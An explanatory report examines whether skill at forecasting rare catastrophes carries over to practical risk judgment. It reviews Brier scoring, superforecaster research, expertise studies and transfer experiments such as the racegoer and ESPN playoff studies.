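# Does Skill at Reasoning About Catastrophes Carry Over to Practical Risk Judgment?

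## What the question asks and how judgment is measured

Catastrophe forecasting means estimating the chance and causes of rare, very large harms, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a loss of human control over artificial intelligence. Such events have little precedent, and forecasters get almost no feedback. Practical risk judgment is the more everyday ability to notice, weigh and act on concrete risks to a particular organization, project or person. Many people need both. A researcher at a small institute might spend the morning estimating the chance that humanity dies out before 2100, and the afternoon deciding whether the institute can depend on a single donor for most of its budget. This report asks whether skill at the first task is a reason to trust someone's judgment on the second.

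The question matters because people known for thinking about catastrophes also run organizations, sit on boards, hand out grants and advise governments. It became pressing within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The movement is a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, and FTX had been a large source of its money.

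The two tasks have very different time horizons, which affects how people get better at them. An estimate about 2100 can't be checked until most of the people who made it are dead, whereas next year will show whether the donor has paid that year's grant. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) note in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that experts predict better where they get regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn, as weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers do. Learning soon and clearly whether a judgment was right is called outcome feedback, and nobody gets it about extinction. The donor decision provides more of it, though perhaps less than it seems, because an organization makes few decisions of that size and five years of punctual payments do not prove that relying on the donor was sensible.

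The available precedent also differs. Many charities have lost their main funder, so the researcher can start with a base rate, meaning how often such events happen, before considering the details of the case. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and even nuclear war has very little precedent. The nuclear-policy scholar James Acton, in a comparison that appears in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, likened forecasting the use of a nuclear weapon to forecasting a present-day US election using only results from before 1804.

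Somebody often already knows whether a donor is sound and may have reasons to hide it, so part of the researcher's job is to ask for accounts, call former employees and notice evasive replies. States and companies also keep secrets that bear on catastrophes, but much of the uncertainty about extinction concerns things that nobody knows. The researcher also has a personal stake in the donor being sound, since salaries and friends' jobs depend on it, which makes it uncomfortable to look hard. An extinction estimate can hurt its author's reputation but rarely threatens their income. The donor question also ends in an action, such as building up six months of reserves, whereas the extinction question can be answered with a number.

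### Three claims about transfer

Transfer means applying a skill learned or shown in one area to another. People use the word for three separate claims. The correlation claim is that people who do well in one area tend to do well in the other. The training claim is that practice or teaching in one improves performance in the other. The evidence claim is that a person's record in one helps predict how they will do in the other.

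Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, among the clerks of one firm, good chess players may tend to be good bookkeepers because quick, careful clerks do well at both, even though chess lessons don't improve anyone's bookkeeping. If each clerk has played only two games, the results are mostly luck, and an employer can learn almost nothing from them about the clerks' bookkeeping. Only the correlation claim is true in that case. If the two skills are unrelated, but every clerk takes the same chess course, learns to check before committing, and makes a tenth fewer ledger errors, the training claim is true. The best players are still no more likely than before to be the best bookkeepers. If clerks win tournaments by skipping bookkeeping practice, trophies are good evidence that a clerk keeps poor ledgers, although neither of the other claims holds. This could also be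 true of catastrophe forecasters, because someone who spends ten years on extinction scenarios doesn't spend that time reading balance sheets.

A course designer needs the training claim, while someone choosing a board member or deciding whether to defer to an expert (adopt the expert's judgment without checking the reasons) needs the evidence claim to hold in its favourable direction.

Readers often stretch a study's finding from one field to another. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 volunteers who forecast 199 events in world politics over two years. Those who did well on one region or question format tended to do well on others, which is good evidence for the correlation claim among political questions. But those questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters saw updated scores whenever one closed. Judgments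 about extinction or a secretive donor get no comparable feedback. On the training claim, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that a century of research has shown how hard it is for training in one subject to have large, repeatable effects on performance in another, even when the two differ only on the surface.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

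Testing any of the three claims requires a measure of good judgment, and researchers mostly look for two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. When a calibrated forecaster calls things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. An overconfident person is right less often than their stated confidence implies. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

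The Brier score combines the two. For yes/no questions, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. In a hypothetical example, three people at the institute each forecast five possible troubles for the coming year, and two of the five occur. The table shows each forecast with its squared error in brackets.

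| Event | Happened? | Informed forecaster | Base-rate forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main donor pays late | Yes | 80% (0.04) | 40% (0.36) | 90% (0.01) |
| Finance director resigns | Yes | 60% (0.16) | 40% (0.36) | 90% (0.01) |
| Auditor objects to the accounts | No | 40% (0.16) | 40% (0.16) | 70% (0.49) |
| Landlord ends the lease | No | 10% (0.01) | 40% (0.16) | 70% (0.49) |
| Regulator opens an inquiry | No | 10% (0.01) | 40% (0.16) | 70% (0.49) |
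| **Brier score** | | **0.076** | **0.240** | **0.298** |

The base-rate forecaster knows that about two in five such troubles happen, and says 40% every time. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the events happened, but they don't help anyone decide which trouble to prepare for. The alarmist separates the real troubles from the false alarms perfectly but still scores worst, having given each of the three false alarms a 70% chance.

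*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) sets out the standard decomposition of such scores, in which the Brier score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus miscalibration, minus discrimination. The uncertainty here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The base-rate forecaster has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination. The alarmist has the full 0.24 of discrimination but 0.298 of miscalibration. The informed forecaster has 0.076 of miscalibration, mostly because the sample is so small that a single event called 80% likely can only have an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. Judging somebody's calibration takes many more forecasts than the five in this example.

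The table uses the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1. Glenn Brier's original runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for every possible answer, both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score on a yes/no question. On that scale, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten real rain forecasts at 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time, the actual frequency of rain, would have scored 0.42. The political forecasting research also uses the 0-to-2 scale. Mellers, Stone and colleagues report an average of 0.30 for their volunteers, compared with 0.53 for spreading probability evenly over the answers. These scores look much worse than they are if read on the 0-to-1 scale.

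Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster says f, the expected score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals q, so forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. A forecast can score well without being useful for every purpose. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) distinguishes closeness to the true probabilities from usefulness to a doctor who has to act on them, and a director deciding about reserves is in much the same position as the doctor.

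A low score may also reflect the questions more than the person's skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different sets of events. We therefore can't test for transfer by comparing a person's score on pandemics with their score on donors. Instead, we have to compare each person with others who answered the same questions, and see whether people who rank high at forecasting pandemics also rank high at judging donors.

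### Why catastrophe forecasts are so hard to score

The Brier score is also a poor measure of skill at predicting rare events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a hundred questions, half of them coin-flips and half about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses at the coin-flips scores about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good on the coin-flips gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1.

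Real catastrophes are rarer still. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100. After a quiet year, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both close to perfect. Even fifty quiet years would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.6, too little to settle a tenfold disagreement. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts after it happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it is more sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then occurs. It works better than the Brier score here, but there are still too few catastrophes to test forecasters on.

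Coelho (2026) shows in *Comparing tail forecasts* that when two forecasters predict extreme outcomes, such as the level that a day's trading losses should rarely exceed, the effective sample size is the number of extreme outcomes, not the number of forecasts. A year of 250 trading days has about six losses beyond a correctly set 97.5% limit. With so few, a standard statistical test can rate the less cautious forecaster as significantly better, whichever is actually better, so a complacent forecaster can look skilled before a disaster. In data from seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results favoring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those favoring the more cautious one.

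After a catastrophe, people tend to give too much credit to those who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared two simulated forecasters, one who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who always predicted far too high. The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller on the most extreme 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). The public tends to look only at those extreme cases, as it did when it credited economists who had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis with superior predictive powers. Correctly predicting one catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the false alarms are counted too.

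Incentives can distort forecasts. Wars and eruptions have no scheduled date, so tournaments often score forecasts of them as soon as they happen. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that a forecaster who prefers early rewards then does best by exaggerating the chance of an event that might happen early. By their formula, someone who sees a 20% chance of the event happening early and a 10% chance of it happening late, and who values an early payoff 1.5 times as much as a late one, should report about 36% instead of 30%. Data from the forecasting site Metaculus fit this prediction.

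For these reasons, the evidence about catastrophe forecasters has to be indirect. Researchers can score them on related questions that resolve within a few years, but this is also slow. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament had known outcomes. Researchers can also use reciprocal scoring, in which accurate forecasters predict the median forecast of a separate accurate group and can see within days how close they came. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, found that people scored this way were as accurate on checkable questions as people scored on the outcomes. On questions that can't be checked, the forecasters and the group they predict might share a mistake.

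A newer method uses a simulated world that can be run many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a city-building game, replayed it 1,000 times from the same point, and used the share of runs with a given disaster as its true probability. They could then score forecasts of rare events directly. All 24 AI models they tested overestimated the probability of these events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. They tested no people, and the models saw only a written summary of the city. Whether skill gained in such simulations carries over to real forecasting is still untested.

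## The case that good judgment is largely one ability

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, with many co-authors, have assembled much of the evidence that good judgment is domain-general, meaning that it works across subjects. Some people forecast world events better than others year after year, on topics too varied for anyone to have studied them all. The same people also do better on unrelated laboratory problems about diseases, engine parts and jars of cookies. They seem to share habits that apply to any subject, such as starting from base rates and revising a view by the right amount when news arrives. Someone with these habits would presumably apply them to a donor's accounts as well as to a pandemic. Mellers, Baker and colleagues cautiously conclude that good judgment "may be a more unitary phenomenon than previously supposed".

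### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, launched a forecasting tournament in which five university groups competed to assign accurate probabilities to world events. Mellers and Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won. Thousands of volunteers made forecasts for the project online. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 83% of them were men, 74% were US citizens and more than half had postgraduate training. IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in early 2012 and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt in autumn 2011.

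Each year the project gave the name "superforecasters" to the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and put them in elite teams for the following year. Mellers, Tetlock and their team report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. If they had reached the top 2% merely by luck, their accuracy would probably have fallen back towards the average in the second year. They came from fields as different as law, pharmacy and photography, and none of them could have mastered all the subjects. Even professional political experts had often struggled to beat simple statistical rules in Tetlock's earlier study.

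Some of this persistence may have come from the elite teams, so people who never joined one provide cleaner evidence. Mellers, Stone and colleagues left the superforecasters out of their analysis of 743 volunteers. After the first 25 questions closed, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the remaining 174. The groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. A single underlying dimension also accounted for a large share of the variation in the volunteers' scores, which suggests that their consistency across regions and question formats had one source.

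The skill is real, then, but a person's score on any one question is very weak evidence of it. The researchers measured how consistent scores were across the 199 questions with Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises both when the items agree more with each other and when there are more of them. Alpha was .88, which is what the standard formula gives if scores on any two questions correlate at only about .04. Luck mostly determines the score on a single question, but it averages out over a hundred. A charity director makes only a few very large decisions in a career, so their outcomes, good or bad, are weak evidence about the director's judgment.

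Mellers, Tetlock and their team describe superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created". The team gives four explanations for their record and thinks these reinforce each other. Superforecasters were more intelligent than the average forecaster and more actively open-minded, meaning readier to look for evidence against their own views. They had learned skills specific to the task, such as giving a government a suitably higher chance of falling within a year than within three months, and making finer distinctions between probabilities. They were more motivated, attempting more questions and updating their forecasts more often. They also had a better working environment, because their teams shared more information, debated more and held more thorough post-mortems than ordinary teams.

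Transfer depends on how much each of these contributes. People bring their intelligence to a new task but not a good team, and someone who is keen on world news may not be keen on a charity's audit reports. Among the 743 volunteers, intelligence correlated .22 with accuracy, about the same as political knowledge. Working in a team correlated .30 and an hour or so of training in probability .17, while the number of forecasts a person made per question correlated .49. The link with intelligence also seemed to weaken with practice. Scores on a test of pattern-finding correlated .22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and .10 on the last 50.

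These figures probably understate how much intelligence contributes in the general population, since the volunteers did about as well as MIT students on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. But most people who work on catastrophic risk are probably more like the volunteers than like the general public, and among the volunteers, effort predicted performance better than intelligence did.

When Mellers, Stone and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters were no more accurate than others. Their advantage came from following the story and revising their forecasts as it developed. That habit would be valuable in someone responsible for an organization, but only if they applied it to the organization.

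### Superforecasters on other kinds of judgment

Accuracy about world events is only one standard of good judgment. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues asked whether superforecasters also do well on three others: coherence (reasoning in line with the rules of logic and probability), consistency (treating like cases alike), and what they call discrimination (treating unlike cases differently). "Separation" is a less confusing name for the last one, because a forecaster's discrimination depends on what actually happens and this kind doesn't.

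They ran two online surveys six months apart. The first drew 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. The second drew 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Some forecasters took both surveys.

One task measured both consistency and separation. Participants read statements of the kind found in intelligence reports, for example that it was "likely" China would seize a disputed shoal before the end of 2014. They then gave the best, lowest and highest number that the expression could plausibly stand for. Superforecasters usually gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. They also placed "almost impossible" and "almost certain" further apart. The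 three groups were about equal on another measure of consistency, how far the number for an expression shifted with the event it described.

The first survey tested coherence with three puzzles. In one, a doctor who suspects a particular disease has to choose between two tests. Many people prefer the test that is more likely to come back positive if the doctor is right, even though the other test better distinguishes the possible diseases. In another, the doctor can order a scan but should decline because the result couldn't change the treatment. The third asked participants to choose two of four data logs to work out which of two enemy teams had sent a message. The logs help only if both describe the same feature of the two teams' messages.

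The second survey included five problems in Bayesian reasoning, which means combining a base rate with new evidence. In the engine problem, 10 parts in every 1,000 have a crack. A screening device flags 9 of those 10, but also flags 10 of the 990 sound parts. Participants had to work out how likely it is that a flagged part is cracked. The device flags 19 parts, 9 of them cracked, so the answer is 9/19, or about 47%. The researchers accepted any answer within one percentage point. The table shows the share of each group that answered each problem correctly.

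| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a useless scan | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Choosing a helpful pair of data logs | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
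| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on every problem, although chance could explain their lead on the data logs and their lead over regular forecasters on the useless scan. The gaps on the Bayesian problems are large, and following the news would not have helped anyone solve those problems.

Superforecasters' better results on Bayesian problems may mostly reflect knowledge of one rule, however. More of them knew Bayes' rule or thought to apply it, but those who got a problem wrong were generally as far off as other people who got it wrong. On the HIV problem, they missed by 25 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for regular forecasters and 22 for undergraduates. A better general feel for evidence should have brought their wrong answers closer to the right one.

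A group can also be better at every skill on average without those skills being closely related in individuals. Across all participants, the correlations between coherence, consistency and separation ranged from .08 to .39 and averaged about .20, so one score typically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in another. Consistency and separation had the highest correlation in each survey, at .22 and .39, but both measures came from the same answers. Anyone who reads "almost certain" as 98% has little room above that number and will tend to give a narrow range. Coherence, which the researchers measured separately, correlated with the other two at only about .15 on average.

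Mellers, Baker and colleagues then combined each person's scores into one composite, which correlated with superforecaster status at .46 in the first survey and .60 in the second. Combining several weak indicators cancels out some of the noise in each.

They also corrected these figures for measurement error, which makes a real connection look weaker than it is. For example, a bathroom scale whose readings varied randomly by several kilos would weaken the apparent link between height and weight. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, which they estimated with Cronbach's alpha. This raised the two correlations to .73 and .84 (the paper's closing discussion gives .82 for the second). These increases imply reliabilities of about .40 and .51.

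Alpha can be low because the component measures are noisy or because they are good measures of different things. In the second survey, the composite's three components correlated with each other at .15, .25 and .39, which gives an alpha of about .52. The reliability was low because the three skills were only weakly related, but the correction treats all of this as measurement error. The correction would have been even larger if the skills had been less related. If their correlations had averaged .10 and the composite had still correlated at .60 with superforecaster status, the corrected correlation would have been 1.2, which is impossible. The raw correlations of .46 and .60 are safer to use, because the corrected figures assume that good judgment is one ability and so can't be evidence for it.

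Even the raw figures partly reflect the choice of participants. Superforecasters were 2% of the tournament's volunteers but 51% of the people in the first survey and 20% of those in the second, and undergraduates with no forecasting experience made up much of the rest. Correlations get larger when a sample includes many people from the extremes. For example, height predicts shoe size better in a mixed group of jockeys and basketball players than among office workers.

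The groups also differed in ways unrelated to forecasting talent. The forecasters were 37 years old on average and all had degrees, whereas the undergraduates were about 20 and had none. The regular forecasters were a closer match, but they had worked alone and without training in probability, while the superforecasters had practised in teams that discussed their reasoning. Motivation may have differed too, since people who have spent months forecasting world politics for very little money may try harder at puzzles than students earning $10.

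Mellers, Baker and colleagues partly answer the complaint about extremes. They suggest that earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy because those studies rarely included people who differed much in skill. Both sides can be right, because the appropriate range of skill depends on the choice someone faces. A foundation deciding between a superforecaster and a person picked at random should look at results for widely different groups. A board choosing among five able researchers who have all spent years on catastrophic risk is working within a narrow range, where skill at one kind of judgment predicts skill at another much less well.

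### Tests and track records

The Good Judgment Project took most of a year each time to find superforecasters. The psychologist Mark Himmelstein, Tetlock and colleagues have since developed a one-hour test, described in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025). They report in the abstract that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .87. The 75% refers to differences in accuracy between people, not to the share of forecasts that came true or to how much of good judgment in general the test captures.

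The forecasts were of figures such as US food price inflation for May 2024. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes data from 1,194 people who made them, with some rounds of forecasts used to predict accuracy in others. The one-hour test includes real forecasting questions as well as puzzles, so part of the 75% comes from using people's forecasts to predict the accuracy of their other forecasts. For an earlier version of the test, a former Good Judgment Project participant writing in the newsletter *Telling the Future* put the total at more than 60%, and the amount the cognitive tasks could explain alone at about 40%.

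Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after Himmelstein and his co-authors controlled for traditional measures of general intelligence. This supports the one-ability view, because both skills apply to any subject, and it suggests that the view is more than a claim about IQ.

In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used data from the same project to study the puzzles alone. A summary of 20 cognitive scores correlated at about .7 with forecasting accuracy in a first sample of 170 people, and nearly as highly among the 1,194. A single puzzle lasting two or three minutes correlated with accuracy at more than .5. It tested for denominator neglect, the mistake of thinking that 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10.

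These correlations are far higher than the .22 between intelligence and accuracy among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, probably in part because the first sample came from Facebook and was less select. The full set of tests was also much longer, at about 100 minutes. Perhaps most importantly, the forecasting questions involved projecting a series of numbers, which is similar to some of the test tasks, and gave people little opportunity to benefit from months of following the news.

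Of the 190 correlations among the 20 scores in the first sample, 188 were positive, so people who did well on one test tended to do well on nearly all the others. This pattern led psychologists to propose a general intelligence, and it is good evidence that abstract reasoning skills go together. Calibration, measured by how well people's confidence matched their results on general-knowledge questions, was one of the scores less closely related to the rest. It correlated at .21 with a pattern-finding test and .14 with a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. A short quiz may be a poor measure of calibration, but with correlations this low, some people could be excellent at puzzles and bad at knowing how much they know. Merkle and colleagues summarize each person's proficiency in a single number because it is convenient for prediction, but they call the assumption behind it "surely incorrect".

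The tests are also better at spotting weak forecasters than at telling good ones from excellent ones. On the 2025 version, a third of known superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile. A foundation could use such a test to screen out applicants who struggle with probability, but it would learn less about a shortlist of catastrophe researchers who all find the puzzles easy.

A track record identifies good forecasters better than tests do. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed two seasons of a later IARPA tournament, the first with volunteers and the second with paid online workers. Tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. Adding each person's record on earlier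 questions raised this to 57% in the first season, using 80 questions, and 53% in the second, using 200. After only 20 questions, past performance already predicted accuracy better than the tests did.

Some of that predictive power came from sources other than past accuracy. Among the volunteers, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their future accuracy better than their estimated skill did until about 40 questions had closed. The paid workers had to make a minimum number of forecasts each week, so they varied less in effort, and estimated skill was the better predictor from the start. This fits the earlier finding that much of the volunteers' success came from continuing to pay attention.

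In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), Atanasov and Himmelstein surveyed more than 20 papers on how to identify skilled forecasters. Measures of past accuracy were the strongest predictors of skill, followed by psychological tests and then measures of expertise. They suggest that organizations could also use forecasters identified this way in "other analytically challenging contexts", citing superforecasters' results on laboratory tasks.

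The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters did about as well as domain experts on the early questions of the 2022 tournament. This is some evidence that the skill extends at least to questions related to catastrophes. It is less clear how far it extends beyond them. Himmelstein and colleagues say their own questions were highly specialized, and they leave open whether their results would hold in other domains.

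### From set questions to one's own affairs

Running an organization is one of those other domains, and a superforecaster's habits might help there. A director who uses a base rate to estimate the chance of losing the main funder, then revises the estimate as the funder's business changes, is doing what the best tournament forecasters did. Since intelligence and persistence help with most difficult work, it would be surprising if good forecasters were no better than average at judging practical risks.

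But in all these studies, someone else had already chosen the questions. IARPA specified the event and the deadline, and volunteers could skip questions they had nothing to say about. The puzzles also supplied the numbers. The engine problem gives the screening device's error rate, but nobody tells a director how often a donor with reassuring accounts turns out to be a fraud. The director first has to notice that there is a question to ask, perhaps while colleagues are celebrating the grant.

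The scoring was also simpler than in real intelligence work. Mellers, Stone and colleagues point out that the Brier score penalized their forecasters equally for false alarms and missed events, whereas for intelligence analysts one error can have worse consequences than the other. They add that analysts who have just been blamed for one kind of error tend to shift towards the other. A charity faces similarly unequal consequences, since it may lose a grant if it wrongly suspects an honest donor but may have to close if it trusts a dishonest one.

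None of the forecasters stood to lose a job or a friend by giving an honest probability, and none had to act on it. A direct test of the one-ability view would follow superforecasters and equally educated, equally hard-working people and compare the results of their own decisions about employers, money and colleagues. Studies of superforecasters show that people who are good at one kind of abstract judgment are often good at others, but they have not measured practical risk judgment.

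## The case that skill stays within the field where it was learned

Many psychologists who study expertise would not expect a good forecaster of pandemics to be a good judge of donors. They see skill as mostly domain-specific, meaning that it works only in the subject where a person acquired it. A chess master, for example, can recognize at least 50,000 patterns of pieces on a board, but these don't help with unrelated tasks such as preparing a tax return. If this view is right, catastrophe forecasters have little chance to become skilled in their own subject, and any skill they do acquire will be of little use in judging a charity's finances.

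### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and then acted on it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) write that they expected to disagree about when to trust experts but mostly agreed. They concluded that a professional's intuition deserves trust when the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and the professional has learned those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

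Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found that they were relying on a range of cues. A few of these were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so even a highly skilled doctor who had treated only adults would have misread them.

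Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that the task matters as much as the person. Some researchers had found that experts performed impressively and others that they performed poorly, largely because the first group studied experts such as physicists and the second studied experts such as clinical psychologists. Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than people's behaviour, faced the same problem repeatedly and got feedback on their performance. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

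Weather forecasters work under very good conditions. The atmosphere follows stable physical laws, forecasters answer the same question every day, and by the next evening they know whether it rained. In a 1977 paper, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler examined about 25,000 rain forecasts from four years in Chicago and found them remarkably well calibrated. Even so, forecasters are less successful with hail than with everyday rain and temperature.

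Contract bridge also qualifies, although luck affects every deal. The side that wins the bidding commits to taking a certain number of tricks, called its contract, and a few minutes later everyone knows whether it succeeded. In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, Gideon Keren (1987) asked players for the probability that the final contract would be made. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, whereas amateurs were overconfident. The amateurs had received equally prompt feedback, so such feedback is evidently not enough without a great deal of practice, and perhaps talent.

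Extinction forecasts meet neither condition. An extinction may well have early signs, but nobody can learn which signs are reliable without past cases or feedback. Kahneman and Klein think that even long-term political forecasts have almost no valid cues.

A catastrophe researcher does get quick feedback on other parts of the job. Colleagues point out gaps in an argument within days, and mistakes in a model are usually found. So the researcher may become very good at building arguments that other researchers can't fault, without getting any better at estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Financial analysts, for example, may be good at judging whether a company will do well but no good at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Success at one part of the work makes people confident about the rest, and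 they can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions come from real skill.

Running a small organization meets the conditions for some decisions but not for others. A director finds out every month whether the budget held, and within a year whether a new employee can do the job. But decisions about very large donors are rare, and the feedback on them can be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach people the wrong lesson "wicked". In his example, an early twentieth-century physician kept correctly predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. Similarly, a donor who is giving away stolen money may pay on time until the theft is discovered, and the director may learn to trust such people a little more with each payment.

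Professional experience may not help much here either. Auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, and Kahneman and Klein report his view that auditors who are expert with hard figures may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. For this decision, a board that takes the domain-specific view seriously therefore needs someone who has investigated many donors and learned how they turned out, rather than simply an experienced manager in place of its catastrophe researcher.

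Someone who favours the one-ability view could object that these conditions apply to intuition. Careful catastrophe forecasters usually write out their assumptions, look for base rates and calculate instead of relying on intuition. Kahneman and Klein say that simple formulas beat human judgment where cues are weak, because the formulas are consistent. General knowledge of statistics may also be more useful there than experience. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein asked 72 people to spread probabilities over five possible ranges of price change for various stocks. Only three did better than a constant forecast of 20% for each range. The statisticians were still the most accurate group, ahead of the stock-market experts, and the bankers came last.

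### Racegoers and basketball experts

Even people who become skilled in one field may not be able to use the skill elsewhere. In a well-known 1986 study, *A Day at the Races*, Ceci and Liker compared 14 expert handicappers with 16 other regular racegoers who were much worse at handicapping. The experts' reasoning was very complex, since the weight they gave to one fact about a horse depended on several others. But the two groups had almost the same average IQ, 100.8 for the experts and 99.3 for the others. General intelligence is the most obvious thing a person could take from one subject to another, and it seemed to have little to do with success at the track.

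*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes a reanalysis that Detterman and Spry published two years later. IQ correlated with picking the top horse correctly at .35 among the experts and −.25 among the non-experts. Neither figure means much with so few people. The experts' true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −.2 and .7, so neither the original study nor the reanalysis can show whether intelligence mattered.

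Ceci and Ruiz later gave two of the expert handicappers a stock-market task that required the same kind of reasoning about interacting facts. In *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn conclude that such knowledge doesn't transfer to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities. A case study of two people can't support a general rule.

Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) ran a better test in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*. The experts were basketball writers, analysts and executives at the American sports network ESPN who had been forecasting playoff series, in which the first team to win four games advances. They estimated a team's chance of winning each of the seven possible games and, separately, its chance of winning the series. The series chance can be calculated from the game chances. For example, a team with a 65% chance in each of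 four home games and a 45% chance in each of three away games has about a 64% chance of winning the series. The experts' series forecasts differed from the calculated figure by 6.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for readers of an ESPN basketball blog.

Six months after the 2015 playoffs, 44 of the experts answered questions about seven jars of black and red marbles. They estimated the chance that, with one marble drawn from each jar, at least four would be black. The proportions of black marbles matched the probabilities that the same expert had given for a real series, so each expert had already solved the same problem about basketball. The average error doubled, from 6.6 points to 13.5. The experts would have done better by repeating the proportion in the first jar. When all seven jars held 95% black marbles, most of them answered 95%, although the correct answer is more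 than 99.98%.

An expert's average error on one task also barely predicted their error on the other, with a correlation of only .08. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the figure comes from 31 people who did four matched problems each. With so few people, the true correlation could be as high as about .4, and with so few problems, chance errors would hide part of any real connection. The tasks also differed in more than their subject. The experts came up with the basketball probabilities themselves, whereas the researchers supplied the marble probabilities. The marble draws were also explicitly independent, whereas an expert might believe that one game affects the next.

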